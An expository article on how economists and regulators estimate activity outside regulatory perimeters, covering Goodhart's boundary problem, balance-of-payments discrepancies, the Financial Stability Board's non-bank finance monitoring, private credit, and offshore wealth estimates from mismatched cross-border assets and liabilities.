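# Measuring economic activity that has escaped a regulatory perimeter

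## Regulated boundaries and the ways to estimate what lies outside them

A regulatory perimeter is the boundary of the activity to which a set of rules and reporting duties applies. A bank inside the perimeter of banking law has to hold capital against its loans and report them to a supervisor, while a finance company outside it may make much the same loans and report nothing. Escaped activity is activity of the kind lawmakers wrote the rules for that now takes place outside the perimeter, legally or not, such as lending that has moved from the bank to the finance company. The movement is called leakage. Because records are sparser outside the perimeter, the amount of escaped activity has to be estimated, and economists, tax authorities and international bodies have devised a range of methods for doing so. Most of these methods were developed for banks, taxes and national borders, but the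 operator of a closed market in which AI agents trade with one another would face a similar measurement problem.

In the United Kingdom, the regulatory perimeter defines the financial services for which a firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), according to the record of a meeting on the subject (HM Treasury, 2026). Government and Parliament decide what falls inside the perimeter, and they sometimes change it. The FCA's perimeter report of March 2026 listed 29 issues at the edge of its remit. Buy-now-pay-later credit was to come inside that July, and ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct are to follow in June 2028. Each such change alters the amount of activity outside the perimeter without any firm doing anything differently, so a series of yearly estimates means little unless the estimator holds the boundary fixed.

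### Why activity crosses the boundary

The usual explanation comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that effective rules penalise firms inside the perimeter relative to those just outside, and so push business out. An effective rule keeps a firm from doing what it would otherwise choose, which often lowers its return on capital. Customers and investors then find better terms outside the perimeter, and regulated firms follow them by opening affiliates there. Before 2007, for example, banks ran structured investment vehicles, separate companies that borrowed short-term to hold long-term securities. In a panic, money moves back to the protected firms just when the unprotected ones most need it. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), which Goodhart co-wrote, adds that if regulated firms are not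 trying to get round a rule, the rule may be ineffective.

Regulating every financial firm alike, or none of them, would remove the boundary, but the 2009 work rejects both options as unworkable. A state that regulated every firm at home would still have a border with other states, which *Border Problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) treats as a second porous boundary. Some activity will therefore always fall outside regulation, and supervisors will know less about it than about the activity they regulate. British supervisors learned this in autumn 1973, when the property market collapsed along with the "fringe banks" that had been doing much of the country's property lending outside the official controls. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and Parliament extended the boundary to all banks in 1979.

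An estimate of how much activity has moved outside a regulatory perimeter does not measure harm, because escape is not always a loss to the supervisor. Foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the large London office development, and *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* records that British bank regulators were relieved that the loans were not on British banks' books.

### Four things that estimates run together

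Figures for a "shadow", "hidden" or "parallel" economy tend to mix activities that have little in common. The OECD's *Measuring the Non-Observed Economy* (2002), a handbook for the statisticians who compile gross domestic product (GDP), criticizes many such figures for lacking a definition of what they are meant to measure.

Some activity is illegal in itself, such as making and selling banned drugs, or becomes illegal because of who does it, such as practising medicine without a licence. Other activity is legal but unreported, as when a plumber does a lawful repair and leaves the income off the tax return. Some is reported in full, but to a different authority. British occupational pension schemes answer to the Pensions Regulator and are expressly outside the FCA's remit, so they appear in the Pensions Regulator's records but not the FCA's. Other activity was never covered. The FCA's rules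 cover business loans below £25,000 to sole traders and very small partnerships, but not loans to limited companies, and successive governments have wanted to keep most commercial lending outside the rules. Asking a general-purpose chatbot what to do with some savings is also outside them, although a chatbot built specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside.

A loan to a limited company has therefore not escaped the regulatory perimeter. It matters to an estimate of leakage only if it replaced a loan that the rules would have covered. To establish that, an economist needs some idea of what would have happened without the rules. Totals for "everything outside" include such loans whether or not they replaced regulated ones.

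The OECD's own categories serve a narrower purpose. By the non-observed economy it means productive activity that is missing from the basic data behind GDP, and it sorts the causes into five groups:

- underground production, which is legal but which producers conceal to avoid taxes, social contributions, labour standards or paperwork;
- illegal production;
- informal production, by small or unregistered household businesses that sell at least some of what they make;
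- production by households for their own final use, such as subsistence crops or a house the owner builds;
- production that statisticians miss through faults in their own data collection, for instance because a business register is out of date or a firm did not return its questionnaire.

*Non-observed economy*, a glossary entry from UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, still uses this scheme. The groups overlap. For example, an unregistered market trader belongs to the informal sector and may also be hiding sales from the tax office. A statistician who wants a total therefore has to count underground production first, then illegal production, then only the informal production not yet counted, and so on down the list. A pension scheme that reports to another regulator fits none of these groups, and it need not be missing from the national accounts, since they can draw on any agency's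 files.

Everything in the scheme must also be production in the sense of the national accounts. The test is consent rather than legality, so a drug sale counts because buyer and seller both agree to it, but theft and extortion do not. Housework is excluded by convention. Tax evasion and capital flight (money that residents move abroad, often out of their government's reach) are not production either, so it makes no sense to add an estimate of capital flight to one of hidden output. A change in the boundary can also change the figures by itself. Italy's accounts left out abortions until the country legalised them in 1978, and the recorded health sector then grew abruptly, if only slightly, partly because statisticians had begun to count activity that already existed.

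### Stocks, flows and double entry

A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the foreign assets a country's residents own on 31 December. A flow is an amount over a period, such as the assets they bought during the year. A stock can change even when nobody buys or sells. In a worked example from the IMF's *Overview of the Integrated Framework*, a chapter of its new manual on international accounts, residents' foreign assets rise by 72, from 1,274 to 1,346. Purchases less sales account for 57 of the increase, and changes in prices and exchange rates account for the other 15. Treating the whole increase as money leaving the country would overstate the outflow by about a quarter.

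Gross figures show each side of an exchange, and net figures show the difference. A country that exports goods worth 462 and imports goods worth 392 has net exports of 70. Netting hides transactions that offset each other. If residents buy foreign bonds for 100 in March and sell them for 100 in October, the annual net figure is zero.

The balance of payments combines these quantities in a record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. Compilers enter each transaction twice. When a resident sells goods abroad for 100 in currency, the exports are a credit of 100 and the currency received is a debit of 100. The current account covers trade and income. A small capital account covers items such as capital transfers and land sold to embassies. The financial account covers purchases and sales of financial assets, including the monetary authorities' reserves of gold and foreign currency.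 If the current and capital accounts together show a surplus of 10, the country must have acquired 10 more in foreign assets than it took on in foreign liabilities, and the financial account should also show 10.

In practice the two sides come from different sources and rarely agree, so compilers publish a balancing entry for the difference. This entry has long been called "net errors and omissions", but the IMF's *Changes from BPM6* gives its new official name as "statistical discrepancy". In the table, the "Complete records" column contains the IMF's figures. The other two columns contain altered versions of those figures to show what happens when an exporter hides 5.

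| | Complete records | Exporter keeps 5 in a hidden foreign account | Exporter also declares 5 less in exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Capital account | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Sum of the two | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Foreign assets acquired, except reserves | 49 | 44 | 44 |
| Reserves acquired | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Foreign liabilities incurred | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Financial account balance | 10 | 5 | 5 |
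| Balancing entry | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The balancing entry equals the missing money when customs officers see the full value of the goods but nobody sees the bank account, so some economists use the entry to estimate capital flight. If the exporter also falsifies the invoice, the same 5 leaves the country but the entry is zero. The IMF warns more generally that errors in opposite directions cancel, so a small discrepancy does not prove that the records are good.

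### The families of method

Nearly all estimates of escaped activity use one of six methods, or some mixture of them.

- Comparing two records of one flow. One country's recorded exports should roughly match its partner's recorded imports; economists call such pairs mirror statistics and look for false declarations in the gap.
- Taking the residual of an identity. The residual is what is left over when recorded items that should balance do not, as with the balancing entry above.
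- Inspecting a random sample. Tax auditors examine returns they have picked by lot and scale up what they find to all taxpayers.
- Using a proxy, a quantity that is easy to observe and moves with one that is not. Electricity use can stand in for output that firms do not declare.
- Reading a price gap. Where a government rations foreign currency, the parallel premium is the percentage by which the unofficial price exceeds the official one, and it rises as more people want to get round the controls.
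- Tracing transactions directly. Investigators follow individual payments through bank files, leaked documents or the public ledger of a cryptocurrency.

### Three questions to ask of an estimate

Readers can assess an estimate from any method by asking what assumption converts the signal into a quantity, what else could have produced the signal, and how long after the activity the signal appears.

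Estimates of hidden activity often depend mostly on an assumption. Some economists estimate hidden output from the demand for banknotes, assuming that people who hide income prefer cash. The OECD objects that these models attribute every change in the pattern of cash demand to missing activity, and it advises statisticians to avoid such whole-economy models altogether. It also concedes that the models get so much attention partly because statistical offices explain their own methods badly. Random audits require less, only a sample that represents all taxpayers and auditors who can find what taxpayers have hidden. Relying on auditors to find it is a real weakness, but an economist can state that weakness and try to correct for it.

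Forensic economics, the study of behaviour that people have reason to conceal, offers a way to rule out some rival explanations for a gap between two records. Dartmouth's *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013), a summary of Zitzewitz's survey of the field, describes a comparison of snowfall reports from ski resorts with those from government weather stations. The resorts consistently reported more snow, possibly because they stood higher up the mountain than the stations. But altitude can't explain why the gap widened at weekends, especially at resorts within driving distance of a big city. A gap that grows with the reward for lying has far fewer innocent explanations than a constant one. Balance-of-payments compilers reason in a similar way about their discrepancy. If it keeps the same sign year after year, something is probably biasing one of the entries, whereas a fluctuating discrepancy suggests that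 the two sides recorded transactions at different times.

Faster estimates tend to be less precise. A trader can quote the unofficial price of a currency today, but the price doesn't show how much is being traded. An audit programme measures unpaid tax fairly directly, but its results may appear years after the income was earned. A rough figure now may be more useful than a good one later to someone who wants to act before a crisis. According to *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, many supervisors in 2007 had neither, and were largely surprised by the banks' dependence on their outside vehicles.

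### Goodhart's law

An estimate can stop working once somebody acts on it. Goodhart's law, in its short modern form, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people benefit from changing it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and notes how widely others have since stretched it. The version most people know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on British universities, which FORRT cites in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers.

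The wordings are not quite equivalent. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real regularities, not flukes, and that these hold only under the institutions in force when the data were collected. A link between cash and untaxed work could therefore fade because shops start taking cards, even if nobody is trying to mislead statisticians. Strathern's wording fits deliberate evasion better. When a rule applies only above a certain size, firms cluster just below the threshold, as Goodhart and his co-authors observed in 2009, and a regulator who counts only the firms above it will underestimate the industry's size. Similarly, an exporter who learns that customs officers compare invoices across borders can arrange for both invoices to show the same false price.

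## How the Financial Stability Board measures finance outside banks

Finance outside banks is easier to count than most escaped activity, because most of it is lawful and most of the firms report to someone. Measuring it means collecting those reports from many countries and deciding which parts matter. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, does this every year with 29 jurisdictions that account for over 90% of the world's GDP. Its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) is the fifteenth in the series.

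### From "shadow banking" to "non-bank finance"

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for the monitoring at their 2010 Seoul summit (Financial Stability Board, 2025). The board set out a two-step method in its October 2011 recommendations, *Shadow Banking: Strengthening Oversight and Regulation*. A policy framework of August 2013 added that authorities should classify firms by their economic function, or what they do, regardless of legal form. The monitoring should therefore still capture a firm that invents a new kind of vehicle for an old kind of lending.

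Both documents have "shadow banking" in their titles. The board has since switched to "non-bank financial intermediation" (NBFI), meaning finance provided by institutions other than banks, central banks and public financial institutions. The old name suggested an unregulated business hiding from supervisors, which poorly describes most of the sector. It includes insurers, pension funds and the funds through which ordinary savers own shares and bonds. Many non-banks are regulated, but not under banking rules. Insurers in the European Union follow capital rules written for insurers, and many money market funds face limits on how long their investments run. The size of the sector therefore doesn't show how much finance is unsupervised.

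### Adding up balance sheets

In the first step, national authorities send the board the balance sheets of each part of their financial system. Most of the data come from national financial accounts, which show what each sector of an economy owns and owes. Supervisors' records and public data fill some of the gaps. The board converts the figures to dollars and adds them up. The world's financial assets came to $503.7 trillion at the end of 2024, of which banks held $191.3 trillion, central banks $34.1 trillion and public financial institutions $21.5 trillion. Non-banks held the remaining $256.8 trillion, or 51.0% of the total.

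The half of financial assets held by non-banks overstates how much business has left the banks. Banks hold 81.3% of all loans, according to the Financial Stability Board. Non-banks hold 61.4% of debt securities such as bonds, and they also own large amounts of company shares. Banks generally hold few shares, so a pension fund that owns them has not taken business from a bank.

Adding up balance sheets also counts some money more than once. If a pension fund puts 100 into a bond fund, and the bond fund buys bonds for 100, together they report assets of 200, although savers have supplied only 100. Pension funds invest heavily through other funds. When a pension fund switches from buying bonds directly to buying them through a fund, the non-bank total rises without any new finance.

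The totals also show little sign of a steady drift out of banking. Non-banks' assets grew by 9.4% in 2024, twice the banks' rate of 4.7%. But from 2018 to 2023, banks' assets grew slightly faster, at 6.3% a year against 5.9% for non-banks, and the non-bank share at the end of 2024 was close to its pre-pandemic level.

These figures also arrive late. The Financial Stability Board published the totals for the end of 2024 on 16 December 2025, and they were still the newest on its data page in late November 2026.

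### Sorting firms by what they do

In the second step, authorities keep only the firms whose activities could cause the same kind of trouble as banks. A bank is fragile because it lends for years but borrows from depositors who can withdraw their money at any time. Authorities therefore look for non-banks that provide credit, or help others to provide it, in a similar way. Some borrow for short periods and lend for long ones (maturity transformation), or promise quick access to cash while holding assets that are slow to sell (liquidity transformation). Others borrow to enlarge their investments (leverage), or transfer the risk of default in a way that may leave them exposed to it (imperfect credit risk transfer). Authorities also include firms whose business may be a way to avoid the rules for banks.

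What remains is the narrow measure, which stood at $76.3 trillion at the end of 2024, or 15.4% of all financial assets. The Financial Stability Board divides it into five economic functions:

- Investment funds open to runs: $58.1 trillion, or 76.1% of the total. A bond fund may let its investors withdraw on any day, although its bonds take longer to sell. If many investors leave at once, the fund has to sell cheaply, so each of them has a reason to leave first.
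- Lending that depends on short-term funding: $6.1 trillion. A car finance company makes loans that run for several years and pays for them by issuing debt due within months. If investors refuse to renew the debt, it has to stop lending.
- Trading services that depend on short-term funding: $4.9 trillion. A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for itself and for clients, lends to clients who want to buy. It can raise the money through a repo, which means selling securities with a promise to buy them back soon afterwards.
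- Guarantees of credit: $142 billion. A mortgage insurer promises to cover a lender's losses, which makes the lender readier to lend.
- Securitisation: $5.3 trillion. A specially created company buys a pool of loans and pays for it by selling securities, whose buyers receive the borrowers' repayments.

A further $1.7 trillion belongs to firms that authorities judged to be involved in such business but could not assign to any one function.

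Authorities make these judgements on what the board calls a "pre-mitigant" basis, classifying each firm as though none of the rules or tools for containing its risks had been used. A bond fund counts in full even if its manager is allowed to suspend withdrawals in a panic. Protective tools differ from country to country, so leaving them out makes the national figures easier to compare. It also reduces the chance of missing a risk. However, a government could use these tools to make its funds much safer without lowering its figure, and the board accepts that the narrow measure may exaggerate the danger.

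The board's formula for liquidity transformation in funds works in the same way. It subtracts a fund's liquid assets from its total assets, adds short-term debts and the value of redeemable shares, and divides the result by total assets. A bond fund with assets of 100, of which 10 are liquid, with no debts and with every share redeemable, would score (100 − 10 + 0 + 100) / 100, or 1.9. The same fund would score 0.9 if it never allowed withdrawals. The formula doesn't account for the manager's power to suspend withdrawals.

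Where the data allow, the narrow measure excludes firms that belong to a banking group and that supervisors already oversee together with the bank. This removes 60.9% of broker-dealers' assets. If a bank sold its brokerage to an independent owner, the narrow measure would rise even if the brokerage's activities stayed the same. That is reasonable for a study of regulatory perimeters, because the business would have moved out of bank supervision.

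Chinese banks sell a product called consigned financial planning, whose assets a bank or its asset management subsidiary manages. Because these assets do not count towards the bank's capital requirements, the Chinese authorities and the board agreed, to be cautious, to include them in the narrow measure. They make up 40.6% of China's funds vulnerable to runs in that measure.

Even a broad rule for which entities to include misses obligations that don't appear on their balance sheets. A company that insures loans may have a small balance sheet but very large commitments, which often aren't recorded on it. Only four jurisdictions report these off-balance-sheet items for loan guarantors, and the board warns that its figures may greatly understate the guarantors' importance. Investors can also build large positions through derivatives without recording them as borrowing. Archegos, an American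 family's investment firm that collapsed in 2021, did this with several banks at once, and none of them had a clear view of its total position.

### Growth without migration

A fund's assets can grow through rising prices alone, and only new money could represent business moving from somewhere else. Equity funds grew by 22.4% in 2024, when the main American share index rose by 24%. The Financial Stability Board attributes over 85% of the funds' growth to higher valuations, so new money can have added no more than about 3 percentage points. Bond funds grew by 13.0%, but inflows accounted for over 85% of that growth.

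The board can separate the effects of asset prices and inflows only for funds that report both, which hold 59.3% of equity funds' assets and 71.6% of bond funds'. It doesn't adjust its headline growth rates for asset prices, so higher stock prices tend to raise non-banks' share of finance even if no customer leaves a bank. Inflows are better evidence that money is leaving banks, but they don't show where the money came from. An investor who buys into a bond fund may have withdrawn a bank deposit, sold stocks or simply saved more.

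Inflation has a similar effect on the figures for some countries. The board converts every year's data at the same exchange rate, which stops currency movements from distorting growth but does not remove the effect of local price rises. Argentina's narrow measure grew by 124.7% in 2024, but inflation was 118%, so the real increase was about 3%.

The board's text gives inconsistent growth rates for the narrow measure. The summary reports 11.7% in advanced economies and 17.0% in emerging ones, but a later section reports 17.1% in advanced economies and 11.7% in emerging ones. The summary is almost certainly right, because advanced economies hold most of the assets and their rate should therefore be close to the overall 12.7%. The annex also shows growth of more than 100% in both Argentina and Türkiye, which would raise the emerging-market average.

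Revisions to the statistics can also produce apparent growth. The reported assets of American lenders in the second function rose sharply in 2021 because statisticians adjusted the series that year to match a detailed five-yearly survey. Without the adjustment, the total would have been roughly flat.

### Where funds are registered

Ratios of assets to GDP can mislead for booking centres, where fund managers register funds for investors who mostly live elsewhere and whose money mostly goes elsewhere. Other financial intermediaries, meaning non-bank financial firms other than insurers, pension funds and firms that only assist other financial firms, hold assets worth about 2,874 times GDP in the Cayman Islands, 209 times in Luxembourg and 15 times in Ireland. The Cayman ratio is this high because of funds registered there, and it does not mean that local lenders have displaced local banks on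 that scale.

A country ratio can miss funds that are registered abroad but affect the country's own markets, as happened in the British bond crisis of 2022. British pension schemes had invested through leveraged funds registered in Ireland and Luxembourg. When the price of British government bonds fell, those funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed the price down further. The funds' assets counted towards the Irish and Luxembourg totals, even though the savers and the bonds were British.

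Adding all participating countries together removes much of this distortion, because a fund appears in the total whichever of them it is registered in. Some offshore centres, including Bermuda and Jersey, do not take part, so the total is incomplete. It can also grow because funds change how they are structured. Hedge fund assets rose by 19.2% in 2024, and the Cayman Islands accounted for 90.7% of the increase even though the number of hedge funds there fell. The Financial Stability Board attributes this mainly to funds investing more in master funds, which are larger funds that pool the money of several smaller ones. If both the smaller fund and the master fund report their assets, the same money is counted twice.

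### Private credit

Private credit is lending by non-banks directly to companies, on terms that lender and borrower negotiate. An investment fund might lend to a medium-sized manufacturer that would once have gone to its bank. Private credit is the form of non-bank finance closest to the lending that Goodhart expected strict rules to drive out of banks. The board's list of causes for its growth includes the changes in bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, low interest rates, the expansion of private equity and borrowers' wish for fast, tailored loans. Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein (2026), whose work the board cites, found that an American bank can earn a better return by lending to a fund that lends to companies than by lending to the companies directly, partly because the bank needs less capital for a loan to the fund.

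The monitoring exercise measured private credit poorly. For the 2025 edition, the Financial Stability Board asked authorities how much private credit they could find in their own records. They identified about $0.5 trillion, while estimates from commercial data providers ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2.0 trillion.

One reason was that private credit had no standard definition in official reporting. Authorities had to guess from other information which firms were private credit lenders, and some firms ran both private equity and private credit businesses. Even when a fund reported that it held loans, the authority often couldn't tell whether the fund had made them or bought them from a bank. This matters for estimating leakage because, if the fund bought the loans, a bank had already assessed the borrowers and lent to them under banking rules.

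Much of the gap in the earlier exercise may also have come from missing submissions rather than from loans that no authority could have found. The Financial Stability Board lists eight jurisdictions that supplied estimates by type of lender, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom is among them. The board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026), published in May, gives an estimate of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for the same date, the end of 2024. About $1 trillion of this is American.

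The board drew the new estimate mainly from regulatory data and notes that it is consistent with other global figures. That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because official and commercial estimates are not fully independent. The FCA's returns have no field that identifies private credit funds, so it finds them by searching for keywords, applying machine learning and consulting PitchBook, a commercial database. American authorities match the names of known lenders against regulatory filings. The European Central Bank uses PitchBook because it lacks access to the returns that fund managers file with EU regulators. An authority that relies on PitchBook may miss lenders that are not in the database.

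Estimates of private credit depend at least as much on the definition as on the data. The May estimate covers direct lending to medium-sized companies. Others include distressed debt, loans that insurers hold, or securities made from private loans. The broadest estimate that the Financial Stability Board plotted includes home mortgages and supply-chain finance, and it needed a separate scale running to $50 trillion. If one published figure for private credit is many times another, the two may use different definitions.

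Authorities have trouble measuring even the part of private credit that is inside the banking perimeter. Banks lend to private credit funds and report their loans to supervisors. From those reports, the board's members could identify about $220 billion of credit lines, including undrawn amounts, while commercial data suggest between $270 billion and $500 billion. The euro area's contribution covered only 12 banks and left out undrawn amounts. In the United States, the data that banks give regulators do not explicitly identify private credit funds, so a loan to one can look like a loan to any other financial firm.

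Better data would raise the narrow measure only slightly, because most private credit funds fall outside it by design. Investors in a typical fund commit their money for years and cannot withdraw it early. The fund borrows little and does not depend on short-term debt, so it has no depositors, or anyone like them, who might run. Excluding such funds is defensible in a test for fragility, but a loan can then move from a bank to a private credit fund and disappear from the banking figures without appearing in the narrow measure. Using that measure to track lending that has escaped regulation would miss one of the fastest-growing examples, since private credit in the United States has roughly tripled since 2019.

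The reason for the exclusion is also weakening. More funds now let investors withdraw at intervals, and more of those investors are members of the public, especially in the United States. Managers often cap withdrawals at 5% of the fund each quarter. In early 2026 several had to enforce their limits, and Bloomberg reported that redemption requests at a $33 billion fund run by the American firm Cliffwater had reached 14%. Under the board's liquidity formula, a debt-free fund that holds only loans scores 1.0 if its investors are locked in and 2.0 if all of them can redeem. The cap reduces the risk of a run, but authorities are supposed to disregard such protections under the pre-mitigant rule, so there is a good case for counting these funds in the first function. The board has proposed that authorities track the share of private credit held in open-ended funds, but it has not yet settled how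 to calculate it.

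## Offshore wealth inferred from mismatched assets and liabilities

Offshore wealth consists of the shares, bonds, bank deposits and other financial assets that households hold through financial centres outside their country of residence. Owning it is legal as long as the owner declares the income where the law requires. No authority collects a balance sheet from every household with an offshore account, so economists infer the total from a long-standing discrepancy in international statistics. Worldwide, the securities that countries report as owned by foreigners exceed the foreign securities that countries report their residents own.

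*The missing wealth of nations* (2012), a working paper by the economist Gabriel Zucman, uses this mismatch to estimate offshore wealth. A journal published it the following year.

### Shares that only one country records

When a French resident owns American shares through a bank in Switzerland, American statisticians record a liability because a foreigner owns the shares. The shares should also count among France's foreign assets, because international statistics assign a security to the country where its owner lives. But French statisticians learn about households' securities by surveying French banks, and no French bank holds these. Swiss statisticians know about the shares but correctly leave them out, since the owner doesn't live in Switzerland. The American liability therefore has no matching asset in any country's statistics.

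Suppose France, Switzerland and the United States make up the whole world. French residents own American shares worth 120, including shares worth 20 that they keep in Swiss banks. Swiss residents own American shares worth 30, and Americans own French shares worth 80.

| | Foreign assets actually owned | Foreign assets recorded | Liabilities recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 120 | 100 | 80 |
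| Switzerland | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| United States | 80 | 80 | 150 |
| World | 230 | 210 | 230 |

The global gap is a simple subtraction:

gap = recorded portfolio liabilities − recorded portfolio assets = 230 − 210 = 20

"Portfolio" covers bonds, fund units and shares, but not stakes of more than 10% in a company, which count as direct investment. Here the gap equals the French holdings in Swiss banks. France also looks poorer than it is, because its net foreign assets are recorded as 20 instead of 40.

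The subtraction gives the right answer only if countries record their liabilities correctly and record every foreign security except those that households keep offshore. Suppose the Swiss central bank owns 10 of Switzerland's 30 and keeps them out of the statistics. The gap rises to 30, but a third of it belongs to the central bank rather than to households. Most of the work in the method is removing such errors.

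Some forms of concealment don't affect the total. If the French resident puts the Swiss account in the name of a Panamanian shell company, the shares still count as an American liability, and French statisticians still don't record them as an asset. If the account holds French shares, French statisticians will probably assume the owner is foreign and record a liability, which also widens the gap. The method leaves out houses and works of art, which people can also own through tax havens.

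### The first estimate

For the end of 2008, Zucman found $40 trillion of portfolio liabilities and $35.5 trillion of assets, a gap of $4.5 trillion. To include bank deposits, he assumed that they made up a quarter of offshore wealth, as they did in Switzerland, which brought the total to $5.9 trillion, or about 8% of the world's household financial wealth. Roughly three-quarters of this was unrecorded, meaning it was missing from countries' published foreign assets. That fraction does not measure how much the owners left off their tax returns.

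Swiss data provided a check on the global gap, because Switzerland was then the only haven to publish the value of the securities that foreigners kept in its banks. At the end of 2008 these came to about $1.5 trillion, a third of the gap. The mix of assets was also much the same, with shares and fund units making up about two-thirds of both totals.

The missing securities were also concentrated in a few places. Luxembourg reported that foreigners owned about $2 trillion of its shares and fund units, but other countries' records accounted for only $1.1 trillion. Luxembourg, Ireland and the Cayman Islands together produced 48% of the gap. Swiss banks mostly sold their foreign clients Luxembourg and Irish funds, partly because neither country withheld tax on payments abroad. Careless record-keeping would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

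The Cayman evidence is weaker because investors usually buy hedge fund shares directly, without a custodian bank that could report them. The United States recorded only $35 billion of claims on Cayman funds, although foreign shareholders had more than $1 trillion invested in those funds. Zucman accepts that part of the missing amount probably belonged to American hedge and private equity funds that didn't know they had to report it.

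### Updating the estimate to 2023

In *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* (2025), Faye, Godar, Zucman and a fourth author repeat the calculation for each year of that period. Their asset figures start from an IMF survey in which 94 jurisdictions and international organisations report the foreign securities they own. Their liability figures come mainly from the External Wealth of Nations, a database that covers 212 countries. They then correct both sets of figures.

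China's central bank owns a vast stock of foreign securities but doesn't appear to report most of them to the survey. To add them, the team assumes that securities made up 85% of China's foreign reserves until 2008 and a rising share after that, reaching 95% in 2012.

Many of the Gulf's oil exporters, along with Iran and Iraq, also report little or nothing, and much of their money sits in sovereign wealth funds. The team estimates their total portfolios by scaling up from US records of the American securities they hold. It assumes that these securities made up 68% of the portfolios in 2001 and 48% from 2011. The estimate depends heavily on this share, since $100 of American securities implies a total portfolio of $147 at 68% but $208 at 48%.

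The survey also omitted the Cayman Islands' hedge funds before 2015. Errors in estimating these funds largely cancel, because the team uses nearly the same figure for what the funds own and what they owe their investors. The Cayman Islands are the legal home of about 1,750 listed companies, including the Chinese internet firms Alibaba and Tencent. The team counts 75% of these companies' market value as portfolio liabilities because it assumes large shareholders own the rest as direct investment. An error in that percentage directly changes the gap between assets and liabilities.

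A newer correction concerns Irish investment funds. Beck and others (2024) found that in 2020 these funds reported over $1 trillion more in liabilities to the United Kingdom than British statistics showed as assets in Ireland. Most of the difference probably belongs to foreigners who use British banks and asset managers, so it counts as offshore wealth. But the Irish funds also own many bonds in pounds, which appeal mainly to British investors. Some of these bonds may be held by the type of fund that British pension schemes use, which had to sell in the 2022 bond crisis. Faye and colleagues, who use Beck and others' results, therefore treat about a third of the difference as ordinary British wealth and remove it from the gap.

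Finally, the team adds bank deposits, which it assumes to be 18% of offshore wealth:

offshore wealth = gap / (1 − 0.18)

The 18% deposit share is an estimate for 2013, but the team applies it to every year, even though savers may prefer deposits when interest rates are high. For 2023, this gives total offshore wealth of about $13 trillion, which implies about $10.7 trillion in securities. With the 25% deposit share that Zucman used in 2012, the same securities would give a total of about $14 trillion.

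Since 2001, offshore wealth has stayed at around 10% of global GDP and fluctuated around 7% of household financial wealth. The yearly movements mostly follow share prices. The estimate for the end of 2023 appeared in December 2025, so the method is too slow to be used as a warning of a sudden outflow.

The IMF survey doesn't go back far enough to calculate the gap before 2001. Faye and colleagues extend the series back to 1980 using missing income. Countries together report paying more dividends and interest to foreigners than they report receiving. In 2008 the difference was $156 billion. Dividing it by a yield of 3.5%, which is typical of cross-border securities, gives about $4.5 trillion, very close to the gap for that year. The same calculation for earlier years suggests that offshore wealth grew from 2% of world GDP in 1980 to about 10% in the early 2000s, as governments removed capital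 controls.

The close match for 2008 is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two gaps partly reflect the same error. Zucman notes that statisticians usually estimate investment income by applying a typical yield to the securities they have on record. A security missing from the recorded assets will then be missing from the income too.

### Assigning the wealth to places and owners

The gap does not show where the accounts are or who owns them. Faye and colleagues answer both questions with a method from Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2018).

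The figure for offshore wealth held in Switzerland comes directly from the Swiss National Bank. The team divides the rest among other centres in proportion to their foreign bank deposits, assuming that people keep their securities where they keep their deposits. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, publishes the deposit data. Many deposits belong to companies, so the team also assumes what share belongs to households: 100% in Panama, 70% in Hong Kong and Singapore, 20% in the United Kingdom and 10% in the United States. If Panama and the United Kingdom reported the same foreign deposits, the team would assign Panama five times as much offshore wealth.

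On these assumptions, Switzerland's share fell from almost half before the 2008 financial crisis to 22% in 2023. Between 2001 and 2023, Hong Kong's share rose from 4% to 20%, the United Kingdom's from 8% to 20%, the United States' from 2% to 10% and Singapore's from 7% to 10%. The paper also reports that "Asian financial centers" reached 37%, but that group includes the Bahamas, Bermuda and Curaçao.

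Faye and colleagues point out that the British figure agrees with recent research by Beck and others and by Milesi-Ferretti (2024). The agreement is partly a result of their own assumptions, because they had raised the assumed household share of British deposits in response to that research.

The team uses the nationality of deposits to find the owners. Swiss banks report fiduciary deposits by the client's country. These are deposits that the banks invest abroad in their own name on a client's behalf. Many of the recorded clients are shell companies in other havens, so the team divides the shells' deposits among countries in the same proportions as the non-haven deposits. For example, French residents own 2.4% of the non-haven deposits, so the team also assigns them 2.4% of the deposits held through havens.

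Owners' reactions to new rules can distort this evidence. In July 2005 Swiss banks began withholding tax on interest paid to residents of the European Union, but only on accounts in the customer's own name. Between the end of 2004 and the end of 2005, Europeans' recorded share of fiduciary deposits fell by 10 percentage points, while the havens' share rose by 8. Zucman concludes that many Europeans had moved their accounts into shell companies. Faye and colleagues therefore set the 2005 and 2006 shares to their earlier average. They also assign 80% of Cyprus's Swiss deposits to Russia, because Russia's recorded share shrank and Cyprus's grew after Western sanctions began in 2014.

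They also test a different rule, which divides the shells' deposits according to who makes direct investments in each haven. Global trends barely change, but the estimates for Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain fall considerably. The rule also produces implausible jumps for Czechia and Hungary, where multinationals make up an unusually large part of the economy.

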